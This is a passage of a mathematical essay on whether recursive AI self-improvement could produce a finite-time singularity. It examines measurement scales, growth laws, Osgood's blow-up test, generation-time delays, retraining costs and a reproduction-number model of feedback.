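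The claim that a machine will be a hundred times as intelligent as the best human physicist depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, but the claim that it will outperform that physicist by a certain date doesn't, because any rescaling moves both scores together. Likewise, Chalmers's AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent human, which requires only ranking the two. His definition of superintelligence requires a scale, because it compares the machine's lead over that human with the human's lead over a mouse.

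The singularity persists under many changes of scale, but no one can observe it. Real data cover only a finite stretch of the curve, and any steadily rising stretch becomes a straight line on a suitable scale.

### An infinity that changes nothing

Some pairs of measures are not similar, because one stops at a finite value where the other goes to infinity. Elo and ExpElo are both finite for perfect chess. CITP reports an estimate that perfect play would earn an Elo rating of about 3600, and the corresponding ExpElo rating is finite too. The ratings stay finite because even a perfect player doesn't beat a very good one every time. If a program errs on 1 percent of its moves, and a game lasts fifty moves, it plays about half its games without a mistake. It draws those games against a perfect opponent, which earns it at least a quarter of the points and puts it within about 200 Elo points of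 perfect play.

Reliability can behave differently. Engineers often measure it by the mean time between failures. Take a machine that does one task an hour, and suppose its success rate rises by one percentage point a year:

| Years from now | Success rate | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
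| 10 | 100% | no finite value |

The last column is the laboratory's p = 2 hyperbola multiplied by ten. It has a vertical asymptote at year 10, but all that happens that year is that the machine stops making mistakes at one kind of task. Nothing about the machine accelerated, and there was no feedback.

Forethought compares the infinite time between failures to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, which disappears under a change of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is different because no change of coordinates removes it.

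### What an infinite time horizon would mean

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, running AI systems on the same tasks, and fitting a curve:

log-odds of success = β·(log h − log t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the success rate is 50 percent. The method adapts a theory of test scores in which a person's ability appears where log h does here. The horizon is therefore an exponentiated ability score, much like ExpElo, and steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

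Unlike Elo points, human hours have a meaning outside the test, but equal multiples of the horizon need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their own difficulty scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like the Celsius scale, so "50 percent more difficult" has no meaning on it.

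The hours also depend on who does the task. In one comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix the same problems. A constant factor like this would raise or lower every horizon without changing the doubling time. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the measure, warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people more work to fix.

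Suppose an AI system could complete 90 percent of tasks of every length that human experts can manage. Its success rate would not fall to 50 or 80 percent at any length, so its 50 percent and 80 percent horizons would be infinite. Its 99 percent horizon would be zero. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* concludes more generally that an AI able to do everything experts can, at some success rate, must have an infinite horizon at that rate. If anyone ever builds such an AI, the horizon will have grown faster than exponentially, with an asymptote at the date the AI is deployed.

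This would be true even if people did all the research at an unchanging pace, so a horizon that curves upwards on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence of self-improvement. The curve still matters a great deal to forecasters who use the horizon to predict dates. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one forecasting model predicts superintelligence in July 2034 with its default settings. If horizon growth stays exponential instead of speeding up slightly, the date moves to after 2045.

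On the usual measure, an infinite horizon would require only 50 percent reliability on tasks of any length like those in the benchmark, not the perfect reliability Forethought claims. Ord is right that the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computation. And since the horizon measures task length, an infinite value wouldn't imply that research had become any faster.

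### What infinite efficiency would mean

Algorithmic efficiency has a more useful unit. Doubling it lets the laboratory get the same AI performance from half as much computation, or run twice as many copies of the same system on the chips it already has. If those copies do AI research, the gain contributes directly to the next round of improvement. A doubling also means the same thing whether the laboratory starts with ten copies or ten million.

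Infinite efficiency would give the laboratory unlimited AI labour of a given quality. Forethought therefore calls growth in efficiency an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computation would make today's kinds of AI system good at everything. Much of these systems' recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance might level off where no such check exists.

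### A test for a measure

Before putting a quantity into the growth law, one can ask four things about it:

1. What does a doubling amount to in practice? If the only answer is "twice the score", the shape of the curve may come from the scoring rule.
2. Does a higher value make the next improvement come sooner? If it doesn't, the quantity may be worth tracking, but dA/dt = k·A^p is the wrong equation for it.
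3. What would have happened if the value became infinite? Where the answer is as modest as faultless work on one kind of task, a vertical asymptote is no reason for alarm.
4. How does the conclusion follow from this quantity? An abundance of cheap AI labour, for example, doesn't by itself show that machines surpass people at everything.

Elo fails the first question as a measure of design capacity. The time horizon does better there but is weaker on the second and third, because a longer horizon speeds up research by an unknown amount, and a system with an infinite horizon could still have quite ordinary abilities. Algorithmic efficiency does well on the first two questions, which makes it the best of these candidates for A, but it is weak on the fourth. Someone who uses it to argue that human intelligence would be left far behind still has to show what the extra labour could discover.

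## Write the feedback as an equation and test it

We can write the claim that better machines design better machines as dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the rate of progress at level A. We have to specify that rate for every level in question, including levels no machine has reached. The growth law k·A^p is one family of such functions. Most people who have proposed equations like this used A for intelligence and gave no scale for it, but the algebra is the same if A is algorithmic efficiency.

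### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide to the relevant chapter, defines optimization power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter. *Modelling Continuous Progress* traces models of this type to one that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008. His model starts from a world where human brains run at a constant speed.

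Bostrom's equation is close to a definition, because any rate of progress equals some effort divided by some difficulty. It makes a prediction only when someone says how both quantities change with A. If effort rises as A^a and recalcitrance as A^b, the growth exponent p is a − b:

- People do all the work and recalcitrance is constant. Then p = 0, and the level rises in a straight line.
- The system does the work, in proportion to its level, and recalcitrance is constant. Then p = 1, and growth is exponential.
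- The system does the work and recalcitrance falls as 1/A. Then p = 2, and the curve is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity.
- The system does the work and recalcitrance rises in proportion to A. The growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing ability, so p = 0 again.

Bostrom defended the third case with the history of computing. According to *Summary*, he thought past gains in hardware and software suggested that intelligence had doubled every 18 months, which he said "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". This follows if human effort was constant, because exponential growth then requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/A.

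Now let the system add its own effort to that of the people. Suppose it contributes as much as they do at level 1, twice as much at level 2, and so on. With time in months, the equation is

dA/dt = (log 2 / 18)·A·(1 + A)

This gives the hyperbola of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, with a first doubling in 7.5 months and a singularity at 18.

Thorstad considers such growth assumptions undersupported, but his claim that intelligence has lagged behind hardware depends on the scale. An objection that doesn't depend on the scale is that Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power, has needed more and more labour to sustain it, as Forethought points out. If past effort rose as A^a while A grew exponentially, then recalcitrance was proportional to A^(a − 1), and a system that does its own research would have p = 2 − a. If effort grew half as fast as A in percentage terms, p would be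 1.5. If it grew just as fast, p would be 1, and if it grew faster, p would be less than 1. An 18-month doubling time is therefore compatible with an explosion, an exponential or something slower, depending on how fast the effort behind it was growing.

### When each improvement is harder than the last

Critics usually assume that recalcitrance rises. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam argued this using computational chemistry as an example. He noted that a dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet the field's problems were still hard, because the work needed to model a molecule exactly rises steeply with its size. He thought designing minds was probably similar. If the difficulty rose with the square of the intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design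 a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

The 70 percent came from an arithmetic error. If difficulty grows with the square of the level of intelligence, a designer who can do twice the work reaches a level √2, or 1.41, times as high, but Naam divided by √2 instead of multiplying. Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a decline would make no sense anyway, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100 percent as intelligent.

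Naam's second post, which Gwern quotes, has a better version. It assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and it reports that almost any non-linear difficulty makes the series converge. This can happen in a simple chain of designers where each starts from nothing, works for the same length of time, and does work in proportion to its intelligence. If difficulty grows as the square of the successor's intelligence, a designer at level A can build a successor at level 2·√A, so the series runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4. A designer at level 4 can do four times the work of the first one, which is just enough to build its equal. If difficulty grows as the cube, the limit is 2.83. If it grows linearly, the level doubles every time without limit.

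The ceiling at 4 exists only because every designer starts from nothing. If each could build on the work already done, as Gwern's remark about copying suggests, the same squared difficulty would produce no ceiling at all. Let W be the total research done so far, and suppose that reaching level A takes W = A^m. The system does research at a rate proportional to A, so

dW/dt = A, which gives m·A^(m − 1)·dA/dt = A, and hence dA/dt = A^(2 − m)/m

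The growth exponent is 2 − m. The toy model that Roth used against the intelligence explosion is the same model, rearranged to give intelligence as a function of accumulated research. If difficulty rises with the square of the level, as Naam would put it, then intelligence rises with the square root of the research, as Roth would put it.

The table starts the imaginary laboratory at level 1, gaining a tenth of a unit per year at first:

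| Total research needed for level A | Intelligence from research W | p | Shape of the curve | Years to level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √A | W² | 1.5 | infinite at year 20 | 14 |
| A | W | 1 | exponential | 23 |
| A^1.5 | W^(2/3) | 0.5 | quadratic | 43 |
| A² | √W | 0 | straight line | 90 |
| A³ | W^(1/3) | −1 | square root of time | 495 |
| e^A | log W | – | roughly the logarithm of time | about 9,200 |

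The boundary lies at m = 1. If the total research needed rises more slowly than the level, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it rises faster, each doubling takes longer. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes an analysis that calls these outcomes a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle". Progress needn't stop in a fizzle. With squared difficulty, the laboratory passes level 4, the ceiling in the other version, after 30 years and continues at the same pace. Progress nearly stops only in the last row. In Roth's simulation of that case, intelligence hadn't reached 17 after a million steps, and in the continuous version it would take about 370 billion steps to reach 30.

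One of Roth's readers suggested plotting the accumulated research W instead, since a system that knows more can do more. With squared difficulty, W grows as the square of time, and even with exponential difficulty it grows almost in a straight line. These curves look far more impressive, but the boundary between slower-than-exponential and faster-than-exponential growth is still at m = 1.

Roth argued that diminishing returns rule out exponential growth, but that depends on how much each discovery helps. In his linear case, each unit of research adds a fixed amount to intelligence. When a reader suggested that a clever trick is more likely to raise efficiency by a percentage, Roth agreed that this would make linear feedback more plausible.

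Suppose every discovery raises A by 10 percent. If each takes the same amount of research, p = 2 and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If each takes 10 percent more research than the one before, p = 1 and growth is exponential, even though discoveries keep getting harder. If each takes 21 percent more, p = 0 and growth is linear. How fast the required research increases therefore matters more than whether it increases, and that rate has to be measured.

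Naam's examples do not settle how fast that is. Finding the exact shortest route through a list of cities, the "travelling salesman" problem, becomes exponentially harder as the number of cities grows. But Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length, and an AI designer, too, may need only a good approximation. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, disagreed with Naam's conclusion but compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

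Improvements can also have large consequences even when they get much harder to make. Gwern points out that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron seems to bring less than the last, yet humans ended up in control of the planet.

### The time it takes to reach infinity

Each of these models could be solved separately, but there is a general test that works for any f. If the level rises at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach any higher level A′:

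t(A′) = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to A′

The model has a finite-time singularity if the integral approaches a finite number T as A′ goes to infinity, because the level then passes every finite value before time T. If the integral grows without limit, the level is finite at every date. Forethought calls this the blow-up condition, and mathematicians call it Osgood's test.

A singularity also requires f to be positive at every level from A₀ upwards. If f falls to zero at level 50, the laboratory never gets past 50, however fast progress would have been at level 51. A stretch where progress is merely slow delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. With p = 2 and k = 0.1, the laboratory would normally go from 50 to 51 in about a day and a half. If progress were a thousand times slower on that stretch, the singularity would come 3.9 years later.

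For the growth law k·A^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, so any growth of this form that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Three examples show that other functions can behave differently.

The first is dA/dt = k·A². Separating the variables gives

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, so A = A₀/(1 − k·A₀·t)

The denominator reaches zero at T = 1/(k·A₀), and the level goes to infinity there.

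The second is dA/dt = k·A·log A, with the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is k·log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. To solve the equation, let B = log A. Then

dB/dt = (1/A)·dA/dt = k·B, so B = B₀·e^(kt) and A = A₀^(e^(kt))

The level is a double exponential of time, meaning an exponential whose exponent is also exponential, and it is finite at every date. The integral gives the same result, because it equals (log log A′ − log log A₀)/k, which grows without limit as A′ increases, though extremely slowly.

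The third is dA/dt = k·A·(log A)². The same substitution gives

dB/dt = k·B², so B = B₀/(1 − k·B₀·t) and A = e^(B₀/(1 − k·B₀·t))

This is the hyperbola from the first example, now in the exponent, and it has a singularity at T = 1/(k·B₀). With one fewer factor of log A, growth would stay finite at all times.

At level 1 the logarithm is zero, so the second and third laws would leave the laboratory stuck there. The table starts it at e, or 2.72, with k = 0.1 per year, and includes the plain exponential for comparison:

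| Years from now | f = k·A | f = k·A·log A | f = k·A·(log A)² | f = k·A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 3.86 | 4.17 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 5.20 | 7.39 | no finite value |
| 9 | 6.69 | 11.7 | 22,026 | – |
| 10 | 7.39 | 15.2 | no finite value | – |
| 20 | 20.1 | 1,618 | – | – |
| 50 | 403 | about 10^64 | – | – |

Doubling times explain why the second law never reaches infinity. Going from level 2 to 4 takes 6.9 years, from 4 to 8 takes 4.1, and from 8 to 16 takes 2.9. The nth doubling takes about 10/n years, which shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the total time does too. Under the third law, doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n², and all the doublings from level 2 onwards take 14.4 years in total. Felten was right that a literal singularity needs doubling times that shrink to zero, but they also have to shrink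 fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Forethought describes a series of functions for which this is true. Multiplying A·log A by log log A gives a triple exponential, a further logarithm gives a quadruple one, and none of them reaches infinity in finite time. But raising the last factor in any of these functions to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

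You can tell little about how high the laboratory's level gets before a singularity from whether the curve has one. Take dA/dt = 0.1·e^A, starting from level 1. The level goes to infinity after 3.68 years, but four hours earlier it is only at 10. If something interrupts the process then, the level has risen only tenfold. The double exponential has no singularity, but it reaches about 10^64 in fifty years.

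### Is exponential growth a knife edge?

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge solution of dA/dt = k·A^p because it requires p to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence if p could be any number. A function such as A·log A seems to need an even greater coincidence, since it grows faster than A but more slowly than A^p for every p above 1.

This argument assumes a power law. Forethought objects that the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption, and that someone unsure which function applies might reasonably give A·log A some probability. Ord suggests how A·log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work, then their combined progress is proportional to A·log A. He concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas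 that become harder to find could easily push growth out of that range. He gives sub-singular growth much more weight once the model includes the time each cycle takes.

Exponential growth can be much less of a coincidence outside the power-law family. Suppose dA/dt = 0.2·A²/(1 + A). The laboratory at level 1 grows by 10 percent a year, and its local exponent there is 1.5, so it seems to be heading for a singularity. But its growth rate can never exceed 20 percent, and at high levels the curve becomes exponential. Changing the constants changes the rate but not the shape. Anything that limits the percentage growth rate without stopping growth has this effect.

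Steady exponential growth can also come from outside the feedback loop. In the economist Charles Jones's theory of growth, as Forethought summarises it, ideas get harder to find, so a constant population couldn't keep technology growing exponentially, but a growing one could. For example, if dA/dt is proportional to the number of researchers times √A, and that number rises by 2 percent a year, A eventually grows by 4 percent a year, even though the exponent on A is only 0.5. So a long record of exponential growth doesn't prove that p is 1, and growth could speed up or slow down if machines replaced population growth as the source of researchers.

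The difference between exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 also matters less than it seems. With k = 0.1 and a starting level of 1, the two exponents give levels of about 13,800 and 37,600 after a century, compared with 22,000 for the exact exponential. The curve with p = 1.01 reaches a singularity only after a thousand years. The knife-edge argument is a good argument against the claim that self-improvement must follow an exact exponential forever, but it gives little reason to rule out roughly exponential growth over the range that matters.

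### What a limited record can show

The test for a singularity depends on f at every level from the present one to infinity, so Forethought calls the blow-up condition global. Faster progress in one range can make up for slow progress in another, as long as f stays positive. A laboratory, however, can measure f only at the levels it has already passed through.

Suppose the laboratory has gone from level 1 to level 100 in 30 years, and its records fit dA/dt = 0.1·A^1.2 perfectly. The following continuations all agree with those records:

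| Exponent above level 100 | Years from 100 to 1,000 | Years from 100 to 1,000,000 | Years from 100 to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, as before | 7.3 | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 36.7 | never |
| 0.5 | 17.2 | 788 | never |

Conversely, if p is 0.8 up to level 100 and 1.2 above it, each doubling takes longer than the last for the first 76 years, but the level still goes to infinity around year 201.

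The problem would remain even with perfect data. Under A·log A, the local exponent is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.1 at level 22,026. An observer who measured p = 1.1 there and assumed a power law would wrongly predict a singularity. As A rises, the local exponent stays above 1 but approaches it too quickly for the integral to be finite.

Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. Forethought imagines a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05·t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential, but the corresponding f is proportional to A·√(log A), so there is no singularity. The measure would still rise about three trillion-fold in two years.

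A measured exponent above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Ord would also look at whether the exponent has been rising or falling and how far the generation time could shrink. According to the analysis quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, returns should worsen before software gets anywhere near infinity, so growth would fizzle out instead of reaching a singularity. That prediction has to be based on knowledge about software, because a curve fitted to earlier levels can't show whether returns will worsen later.

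A more modest conclusion requires knowing much less about f. The time to reach a thousand depends only on f between the present level and a thousand, so the three continuations give times that differ by a factor of about 2.3. For a million, the factor is 47.

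## Add the time each cycle takes

In the equations so far, research speeds up the instant the laboratory's system improves. A real laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into a successor, then train, test and deploy that successor before research speeds up. The time one such cycle takes is called the generation time, and including it changes which curves can reach infinity.

### Faster computers that design faster computers

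The speed explosion, with doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on and add up to four years, is a simplified version of an older model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and s the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then, with t in years,

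dc/dt = s·x

d(log x)/dt = 0.173·c

In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and cheaper computing buys more of them. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. The constant 0.173 makes the cost halve every four years while the community stays at 1. Once machines have doubled the community, the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = 0.087·(c² − 1) + s

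When c is large, this is close to the growth law with p = 2, and the community becomes infinite in finite time for any positive level of spending. At s = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff put the infinity 4.62 years away for s = 1, 11.11 years away for s = 0.1 and 21.51 years away for s = 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending delays it by only about 17 years. His equation gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier than the ones he reported.

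Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still considered it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. In his equations, the community reaches that size about six weeks before the infinity, when the cost of computing is halving every 15 days. To keep up, manufacturers would have to design, make and install much better chips every few weeks, but the equations contain no term for the time this takes.

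### How much faster each generation has to be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how strongly knowledge must speed up computers for growth to reach infinity in finite time. He let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and first assumed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. This could happen if a better algorithm, a better chip layout and a smaller circuit each doubled the speed independently. If people do the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and speed exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research at a rate proportional to their speed, both quantities reach infinity in finite time.

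Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. V = e^√W still produced a singularity, while V = W produced exponential growth. V = W² also produced a singularity, which surprised him because he had expected none in that range. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec found that raising W to any power above 1 is enough for a singularity, but multiplying it by a single logarithmic factor is not. Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic factor. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil reasoned that a network with n users is worth about log n to each of them, and so n·log n in total.

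In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord restates Moravec's threshold in terms of generations. Suppose each generation of computers takes the same amount of research to design, and the first takes a year. If the nth generation of designers works n times as fast as the first, it needs 1/n years. The table gives the total time in years for this speed-up and two faster ones:

| Generations completed | Speed rises as n | Speed rises as n^1.01 | Speed rises as n² |
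|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.90 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 7.25 | 1.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 1.64 |
| Infinitely many | never | 100.6 | 1.64 |

After a million generations, the first two columns differ by less than a year, but only the second has a finite total. The exact threshold lies between them, at a speed-up of n·log n·log log n and so on. The same product marked the threshold for a singularity in the continuous equations.

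### A theorem about cycles

Ord turns this into a general result. Number the trips round the loop 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that trip n takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to the level. The level has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the cycle times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, the level never rises by more than that total, however many cycles there are. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date, and together they raise the level past every finite value.

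Doing very well on one condition can't compensate for failing the other. Ord gives two examples. In the first, cycle n takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from level 1, the system reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in its first three cycles. After the fourth, just over two years in, its level has 620 digits, but it never reaches infinity. In the second, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the level. This system gains only about 14 units in its first million cycles, but it reaches infinity before year 101.

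A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of compounding in a finite time, and a fixed delay in each round prevents this. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl builds up in roughly ten steps per second, however powerful the amplifier is.

The same limit applies if generation times shrink but never fall below some floor. Take the laboratory with p = 2, which reaches infinity at year 10 in the continuous equation. Now suppose that its improvements take effect only once a year, so that each year adds 0.1·A², with A fixed at its value at the start of the year:

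| Years from now | Continuous feedback | Yearly feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | no finite value | 6.1 |
| 15 | – | about 16,000 |
| 20 | – | more than 10^103 |

The delay removes the singularity, but the level still becomes extremely large ten years later. Growth is roughly doubly exponential, because each year's level is eventually about a tenth of the square of the previous year's. In the continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity is a narrow special case. Ord concludes that it becomes the default once cycles take time.

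### Generation time is not doubling time

A loop that doubles the level every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. The doubling time combines how long a cycle takes with how much it raises the level, and Ord's theorem depends on treating the two separately.

In the yearly example, the level rises about 41-fold between years 14 and 15, doubling every 68 days. Between years 19 and 20, it doubles about every two days. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time remains exactly one year. Falling doubling times mean that growth is faster than exponential, but they aren't enough to tell whether a singularity lies ahead.

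For this reason, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He would want separate figures for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for the later stage in which it practises on problems with checkable answers.

### The laboratory with a floor

The laboratory with p = 1.2 had a first doubling of 8 months, and each later doubling took 0.87 times as long as the one before. Treat every doubling as one cycle, and suppose that no cycle can take less than three months. The first eight doublings are unaffected, since the eighth takes 3.03 months. The ninth would have taken 2.6 months and now takes 3, as does every doubling after it. Here are the total times in months, with two other floors for comparison:

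| Doublings | No floor | 1-month floor | 3-month floor | 6-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about 1,000-fold) | 46 | 46 | 47 | 63 |
| 20 (about a million-fold) | 58 | 59 | 77 | 123 |
| 30 (about a billion-fold) | 61 | 69 | 107 | 183 |
| Every finite level | 62 | never | never | never |

With a three-month floor, the thousandfold gain comes one month later than it would without one. The singularity at month 62 disappears, and growth settles into an exponential that multiplies efficiency by 16 every year. By month 62 the laboratory has finished 14 doublings, so its efficiency is about 16,000 times its starting level. The floor makes almost no difference to someone worried about a thousandfold gain within five years, but it delays a billionfold gain by almost four years.

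In the path Ord roughly expects, progress would start at the exponential rate set by human researchers. It would then grow faster than exponentially while automation shortened the cycle, and settle into a much faster exponential once the cycle could not get any shorter. Eventually the level itself would approach a limit.

Growth is exponential here because each cycle brings one doubling. If better systems also made larger percentage gains per cycle, growth would remain faster than exponential even with the floor. Suppose a laboratory's cycles all take three months from the start, and its gain per cycle is proportional to A^1.2, with the same initial rate of progress as before. It begins more slowly and needs 81 months for a millionfold gain, compared with 77 in the table. But after ten years it reaches about 10^41 times its starting level, while the laboratory that doubles once per cycle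 reaches about 10^10. A floor on cycle time always rules out a singularity, but it leads to exponential growth only if the percentage gain per cycle also levels off.

The minimum cycle time depends on the loop. In Ord's examples, a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and changes to the software that surrounds a model and directs its tool use take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. A model that kept rewriting this software without changing itself would probably soon run out of useful changes, so the slower loops would still matter.

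### Would retraining block the explosion?

The cycle that people most often cite as an obstacle is training a new model from scratch. In a Forethought research note labelled as rough, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether this would stop self-sustaining acceleration from better software on a fixed stock of chips, which is what he meant by a software intelligence explosion. He estimated that training a leading model takes about three months.

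Davidson's central estimate was that, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. This corresponds to p = 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, the laboratory's exponent. With retraining, the whole cycle runs twice as fast only if the training run also takes half as long. One way to shorten the run is to give up a gain in capability. After training efficiency doubles, the laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time on the same chips. This uses up one software doubling, so each doubling of the pace takes six instead of five, and p falls to about 1.17.

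If the laboratory's first doubling still takes 8 months, ten doublings now take 50 months instead of 46, and the singularity moves from month 62 to month 73. This fits Davidson's estimate that acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters more if the explosion would otherwise be faster. If one software doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, it would take two with retraining, and p would fall from 2 to 1.5.

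Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, in which the delay was much longer. It begins when AI has just automated the research and software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. Half the available computation then goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
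|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two analyses differ because of what happens before full automation. In the first, training runs have been getting shorter as progress speeds up, so they are already brief when the explosion starts. In the spreadsheet, automation arrives suddenly, when training runs are still as long as before. A company that expected automation could shorten its runs in advance, though the resulting models would be somewhat less capable.

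Some of the assumptions exaggerate the delay. The first analysis assumes that research stops during training, although a laboratory can look for better algorithms while its next model trains. The spreadsheet leaves out improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as running the model more efficiently or giving it better tools. Other assumptions understate the delay. The training run can keep getting shorter only if the laboratory can divide the work among enough chips at once. Davidson says that if the laboratory can't, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

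Neither analysis sets a minimum time for a training run. The spreadsheet reaches infinity because it models retraining as continuous, so each improvement starts to help before a full training run has finished. Ord expects the time to train a new generation to stop falling at some point, which would end the approach to infinity. This is compatible with Davidson's main conclusion, since progress could accelerate for years before that point. If full training runs could never take less than three months, and each brought one doubling, the laboratory's progress would follow the three-month column of the earlier table.

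### Fast progress without self-amplification

A more general model of delay separates the pace of research from the strength of the feedback. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale. He then asks what happens to one small extra improvement. It makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. His reproduction number compares the two effects:

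R = χ·a/σ

Here a is the recursive gain, or how strongly better AI could raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly further progress gets more difficult. The extra improvement leads to larger improvements in later cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

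This is closely related to the growth exponent. Let A be the number of times cheaper the tasks have become, so that Burtsev's measure is log A. If χ, a and σ are constant and there is no delay, his equation reduces to the growth law with

p = 1 + χ·a − σ

R is then above 1 exactly when p is above 1. An extra improvement that just reproduces itself corresponds to exponential growth.

R doesn't depend directly on the amount of money, computation or human effort. In the basic model, ten times as much effort makes the feedback ten times as fast, but it also uses up easy discoveries ten times as fast, so the balance stays the same. A laboratory with R = 0.8 and a huge budget may progress much faster than one with R = 1.2 and a small budget, though only the second is amplifying its own improvements. A steep curve on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification. More money could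 still change R indirectly, for example by helping more improvements pass testing.

The delay limits how fast the amplification can go. If an improvement takes a time τ to come back as better research, then for a fixed R above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement can grow at a rate of at most

(log R)/τ

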